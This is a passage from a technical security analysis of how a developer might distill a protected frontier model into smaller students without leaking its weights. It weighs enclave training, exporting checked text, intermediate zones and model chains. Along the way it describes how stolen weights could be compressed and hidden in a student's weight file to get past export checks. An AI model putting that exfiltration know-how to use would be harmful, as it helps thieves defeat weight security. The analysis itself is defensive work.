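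| The student's weights | The developer's product, without its safeguards | Whatever the student didn't learn |

Losing the weights is the worst of these because it makes the other losses possible. At the speeds assumed earlier, a thief with the teacher's weights could generate a million new worked solutions in about 22,000 accelerator-hours, for roughly $67,000. A thief with only the training set would still have to build a teacher, which cost $150 million in the worked example. The weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). A training set might reveal some techniques too, especially if the developer stores the teacher's instructions and grading criteria with it.

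For a thief with little computing power, the training set might be nearly as useful as the weights. Running the teacher takes dozens of linked accelerators, while a small student trained on that set can run on one or two. The training set is also easier to steal, since a million solutions take up 1 percent as much space as the weights and have to leave the enclave.

The developer can reduce this loss by choosing what the teacher writes. Thiergart and colleagues worry most about a model that can automate AI research, which a rival state could use to build better models. If the training set covers ordinary customer work but not AI research, a thief can use it to train a good commercial assistant but probably not an automated researcher as capable as the teacher.

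## Where should the students be trained?

A developer should probably train its students in a guarded zone just outside the weight enclave, using text and short scores that have passed the enclave's checks. Training them inside the enclave makes sense mainly if they need soft targets in bulk. The serious drawback is that a student's weight file could hide far more of the teacher than checked text could.

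The developer has four main options:

- train students inside the enclave and export only their weights
- export checked text and train students on an ordinary network
- place an intermediate zone around the enclave and train students there
- pass knowledge outward through a chain of progressively weaker models

To compare them, also suppose that the student in the worked example has 200 billion parameters at one byte each, with 20 billion active for each token. Its weight file is then 200 GB, a tenth the size of the teacher's.

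### Training inside the enclave

Soft targets for all of the student's pretraining text would be thousands of times the size of the teacher's weights, but none of that data leaves the enclave if the student trains inside it with the teacher. In SC-7(10), the control that requires an upload limit, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies can put systems that need large volumes of data inside the enclave. For the details they refer to SC-7(21), which reserves the enclave for work that needs direct access to the weights and places other systems, including lower-risk models, outside. A student in training is a lower-risk model that needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights. The draft therefore gives a reason to train it inside the enclave, because of the volume of data, and a reason to train it outside, because it doesn't need the weights.

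Training a student inside allows every kind of teacher work, including live scoring with full lists of probabilities or hidden states. The training set also stays inside, so a thief can't copy it from a less protected network. Only the student's weights and some progress reports have to leave. At the cap of 5.5 GB a day, sending out the 200 GB weight file would take about five weeks.

The enclave would need another 770 accelerators for 90 days to train the student. Adding the 3,400 used for teaching and for producing pretraining soft targets brings the total to about 4,200. The developer would also need capacity for failed runs and for the small experiments that come before a large run.

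The bigger drawback is slower research. The enclave runs only tested and signed code, so engineers can't stop a faulty run, edit the code and restart it the same afternoon. Thiergart and colleagues don't say how long approving a change would take, but if each approval took three days and a project needed 20 changes in a row, approvals would add two months. Engineers could avoid some of the delay by developing their code on the wider SL5 Network, with a less capable model in place of the teacher. Fixes for problems that appeared only with the real teacher would still need approval.

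Training students inside the enclave would also make theft easier to hide. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered whether an attacker could distill a model into a smaller one that would be easier to take out, and thought this would be hard to hide because it would occupy many chips for a long time. In an enclave that trains students, those chips are already running a distillation job. An intruder might only have to change the data, for example so that a student meant for office work also learned the teacher's skill at AI research.

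### What a student's weight file could hide

Inference verification works on text because a seed determines which token the teacher should have written. A student's weights have no such obvious correct values. Many slightly different weight files would make equally good students, and an intruder could choose among them to encode data.

The size of the student's file limits how much data can be hidden in it. A 200 GB file can't hold more than a tenth of the teacher's uncompressed weights, and the student itself needs much of that space. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that companies commonly run models at a half or even a quarter of their original size. If the student would work almost as well with four bits per weight as with eight, about half of its file, or 100 GB, is free for hidden data. That is about 50 times the 1.9 GB that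 could get past the checks in 500 billion tokens of text.

The thief can take the weights out over repeated exports, and can compress the teacher first so there is less to export. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight. After some retraining, its accuracy on a broad knowledge test was 1.6 percent lower than before compression. They suspect that larger models can be compressed further, since the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model showed little error at 0.1 bits each, but they didn't test how well that compressed model worked.

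| Form of the teacher's weights | Size | Student exports needed, at 100 GB each |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 TB | 20 |
| 1.15 bits per weight, as tested on a small model | 290 GB | 3 |
| 16-fold compression, as assumed earlier | 125 GB | 2 |
| 0.1 bits per weight, suggested for larger models | 25 GB | 1 |

The 10 percent limit is much weaker than it looks, because a developer that released a new student every three months would take about five years to make 20 exports but less than a year to make three.

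The thief also needs copies of the students' files. Anyone can download a student whose weights the developer publishes. If the developer only sells access, the thief has to break into the servers that run the student, which probably have weaker protection than the enclave.

Smaller exports would help. A student with 20 billion parameters, all of them active, would take up only 20 GB. The developer could also pretrain the student outside, bring it into the enclave for the last stage of training, and export only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies an existing model. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives 10 to 200 MB as a typical size. A 200 MB adapter would take under an hour to export and could hold at most 0.01 percent of the uncompressed teacher. However, an adapter for a large student might have to be bigger, and it might not hold everything the student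 learned.

### Cleaning the file before export

The last few bits of each weight matter least to the model, so the simplest way to remove data hidden in them is to overwrite them or round them off. In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) hid malware in four small models that stored each weight in 32 bits, then overwrote the last 19 bits of each weight with a pattern unrelated to the malware. Anyone who then tried to read the malware back would get about half its bits right, which is no better than guessing, and the models' accuracy changed by less than 1 percent. Rounding the weights to 8 bits also worked. Error-correcting codes didn't help the attacker, because the overwritten information no longer existed.

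The worked example's student has only 8 bits per weight, so it lacks this large and easy hiding place. Rounding to 4 bits would halve the file, but an intruder who expected that could hide data in the bits that remained. Foundjem and colleagues make no promise about data in the more important bits, or about anything an attacker adds after the cleaning. Attackers may also switch to methods that don't rely on exact bits. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) notes that small changes to the weights badly damage data stored in exact bits, and introduces a hiding method meant to avoid this weakness.

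Hospitals face a similar problem when they let outside researchers train models on patient scans inside a secure data store, then have to decide whether the models may leave. Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025), in *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack*, point out that the researchers who built the models often won't accept a ban on exports. They tested adding random noise to the weights to destroy any images hidden there. Noise strong enough to ruin images stored in the sturdiest format also seriously harmed the model. But that format took up so much space that 30 to 40 times fewer images fit, so adding noise can slow a theft without preventing it.

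Li and colleagues suggest that the hospital itself fine-tune each model until every weight has changed. Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, tested a version that changes the model's early layers the most. On one set of chest X-rays, the similarity between stolen and original images fell from 85 to 21 percent, and the model became slightly more accurate. In a test with larger X-rays and a different attack, the model didn't regain its usefulness. Thellier and colleagues expect that attackers who know about the defense could design around it.

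Fine-tuning the worked example's student on a billion tokens would take only about 80 accelerator-hours. The developer would have to do this on separate machines that had never held the teacher's weights. Cleaning a machine that had held them would not be enough, because an intruder who controlled the cleaning could put the data back.

### Reproducing the training run

Rerunning the training would be a stronger check, because it could show that the weights are exactly what the recorded data and code should have produced. But training is hard to repeat exactly. Two runs that start from different random weights end in different but equally good models, and even runs that start from the same weights can produce different final weights as tiny rounding differences build up.

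Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, deal with this by rerunning short segments. The person training the model saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model and its training state, at the start of each segment and commits to it before knowing which segments the verifier will pick. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier reruns k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is at least

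1 − (1 − s)^k

If a tenth of the segments are fake, 44 checks give a 99 percent chance of finding one. The tests used models with at most 500,000 parameters, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again. Most of that compute went to a full reference run, which the verifier uses to learn what honest training looks like.

Random checks are better at catching a faked training run than at catching smuggled data, because a smuggler may have to alter only the end of the run. If an intruder writes hidden data into the weights during the last of 10,000 segments, 44 random checks will find it less than half a percent of the time. The method of Nguyen and colleagues also allows small numerical differences, so data could be hidden in the last bits of the weights. To rule out hidden data, the developer would have to rerun all of the training and get exactly the same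 file.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can rerun any single step, even on a different type of chip, and get an identical result. They fixed the order of the training data, of the additions inside each chip, and of the sums that combine results from different machines. This made the main calculations several times slower than usual. Saving every checkpoint also takes a lot of storage. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which covers audits of fine-tuning, describes a method that saves fewer checkpoints and recomputes the steps in between, but this also depends on exact repeatability.

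If exact training were three times slower, the worked example's student would need about 2,300 accelerators instead of 770, and a full rerun would need another 2,300. Together, these would raise the cost of producing the student from about $5 million to $30 million, compared with $150 million for training the teacher. A developer that used a single type of chip could probably avoid part of the slowdown, because Donaghy and colleagues accepted some of it to get matching results across different hardware. But their model has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the student, so the method is still unproven at the student's scale.

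An exact match shows only that the weights follow from the recorded data, code and seeds. An intruder could still plant secrets in the training data for the student to memorize, so the teacher's outputs need separate checks.

### Exporting checked text

If the student trains on an ordinary network, only text has to leave the enclave. The teacher writes worked solutions, the operators discard the bad ones and verify the rest, and the accepted text leaves as a finished batch. Verification would need fewer than 100 extra accelerators inside the enclave. The student's weight file adds no further risk of a leak, because it can't contain any hidden information that hasn't already passed through the checked text.

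This option slows research the least. Engineers can write code freely and train as many students as they like on the same data, and they wait only when they want new text from the teacher. Operators would have to screen new instructions for the teacher but probably wouldn't need to sign new software, because instructions are data rather than code.

A student outside the air gap can learn only from batches, which Ma and colleagues found less effective overall than live scoring, especially for software engineering. The training set also sits on a less protected network, where a thief could copy it.

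### An intermediate zone

Greenblatt proposed three zones, with limits on uploads from the inner two. The inner data center holds the weights, an intermediate one on the same site serves approved researchers, and the outer one serves customers. Much research data never has to leave the site, so researchers can use the model heavily without sending much out. In Thiergart and colleagues' layout, the SL5 Network outside the enclave can serve as the intermediate zone.

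A student in this zone sends its answers into the enclave and gets back text, grades and scores. After training, the student's weight file crosses the outer boundary, probably on an encrypted disk. The zone needs the 770 accelerators for the student, in a building that meets the SL5 physical standard. The enclave needs extra machines only for checks.

The inner boundary protects the weights only if the teacher's output is small. The table assumes the developer sets the inner cap just high enough to finish each job in 90 days.

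| What crosses the inner boundary | Cap needed per day | Time for the teacher's weights to cross |
|---|---|---|
| A million worked solutions | 0.2 GB | 25 years |
| On-policy scores for 82 billion tokens, one number each | 1.8 GB | 3 years |
| The same scores, 32 entries per token | 117 GB | 17 days |
| Soft targets for 20 trillion tokens, 12 entries each | 8 TB | 6 hours |
| Soft targets for 20 trillion tokens, 64 entries each | 57 TB | 50 minutes |

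Worked solutions and single-number scores are therefore well suited to the zone. Longer lists of probabilities weaken the inner boundary considerably, and soft targets for the full pretraining text make it almost useless. A thief who got the weights into the zone would still have to get them past the air gap, but the zone has more people in it and its code is less carefully tested.

With a tight inner cap, the student's file is also less dangerous than it would be if the student were trained inside the enclave. The machines that train the student never hold the teacher's weights, so any weight data hidden in the file must already have crossed the inner boundary. Cleaning the file is then a second safeguard.

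Researchers would have to work in secure offices without an internet connection, which is slower than ordinary development but much faster than working in the enclave. A live link also lets more machines use the teacher. Greenblatt warns that a hacker could secretly run the model without removing the weights. This is probably much less harmful than stealing them, but it could still cause serious problems.

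### A chain of weaker models

In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg proposes nested tiers of models. The most capable model sits in the center under the strictest upload limit, and each tier further out has a weaker model and a looser limit. The tiers pass the strongest model's answers outward in compressed form. Rinberg thinks developers could build this system today if every tier reproduced the text exactly. A version in which weaker models summarize or reinterpret the answers isn't ready, because it would need a reliable way to detect errors.

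A developer could use a similar layout to train models instead of passing on answers. In the example, the sealed teacher could generate 40 billion tokens of worked solutions to train the middle-sized model suggested earlier, which has 60 billion active parameters. One group of 64 accelerators could generate this text, and all 80 GB would leave the enclave in about two weeks. The middle-sized model would then supply all of the student's soft targets.

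Most of the computing would happen outside the innermost enclave. Training the middle model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 2,300 accelerators for 90 days. Scoring the student's text and training the student would each take another 770. The soft targets would still come to 5.1 PB, so the student would have to train next to the middle model. Training the middle model first would add about three months to the first release, but later students could reuse it.

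Each step can lose some of the teacher's ability. If each step preserved 90 percent, two steps would preserve 81 percent and three about 73 percent. The loss might be smaller in practice, because the middle model is closer in ability to the student than the sealed teacher is.

Rinberg points out a more basic limit: tiers are useful only if weaker models are less dangerous. If every model above a certain level counts as extremely dangerous, the middle model needs nearly the same protection as the teacher, and the developer has to guard two models instead of one.

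### Would developers accept the cost?

Teacher work could add little to the risk for a developer that already uses its strongest model for research in an enclave. The 10,000 research agents considered earlier would keep about 130 copies of the weights running, and teaching without pretraining soft targets would add 13 more. A million worked solutions would use four days' worth of the yearly upload allowance, and the slow leak that current checks might miss would carry 38 MB, or 0.002 percent of the weights.

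This argument assumes that the enclave, the upload limit and the checks already exist. Thiergart and colleagues describe some of their requirements as "significant departures from current day standard practice", and they aim to let companies reach SL5 within six months of choosing to. A company that hasn't made that choice would have to pay for the whole system just to protect its teacher.

Delay is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Even exact training with a full rerun would add only about $25 million to the student's cost, but a competitor that trained its students in the ordinary way could fix mistakes the same day and release sooner. This is a strong objection to training inside the enclave. It is a weaker objection to exporting checked text, which leaves the engineers' daily work almost unchanged, or to using an intermediate zone where they can still write and run their own code.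 A developer could train the student on checked text first and move it into the zone only for live scoring at the end of its training.

| | Inside the enclave | Checked text, trained outside | Intermediate zone | Chain of weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What leaves the enclave** | Student's weights, 200 GB | Text, 20 GB per million solutions | Text and single-number scores, about 180 GB | Text, 80 GB |
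| **What reaches the outside** | The same file | The same text | Student's weights | Student's weights |
| **Extra accelerators in the enclave for 90 days** | 770, or about 4,600 with exact training and a full rerun | Fewer than 100, for checks | Fewer than 100, for checks | Fewer than 100, for checks |
| **Accelerators elsewhere for 90 days** | None | 770 | 770 | About 3,900 |
| **Effect on research** | Severe: every code change needs testing and a signature | Slight: engineers wait only for new text | Moderate: free coding, but in secure offices | About three months' delay before the first student |
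| **Teacher work permitted** | All kinds | Batches only, without bulk soft targets | Batches, live grading and single-number scores | Batches from the teacher; all kinds from the middle model |
| **Main weakness** | The student's file could hide about 100 GB | Weaker students and an exposed training set | More people and machines can use the teacher | Lost ability, and a middle model that may itself be dangerous |
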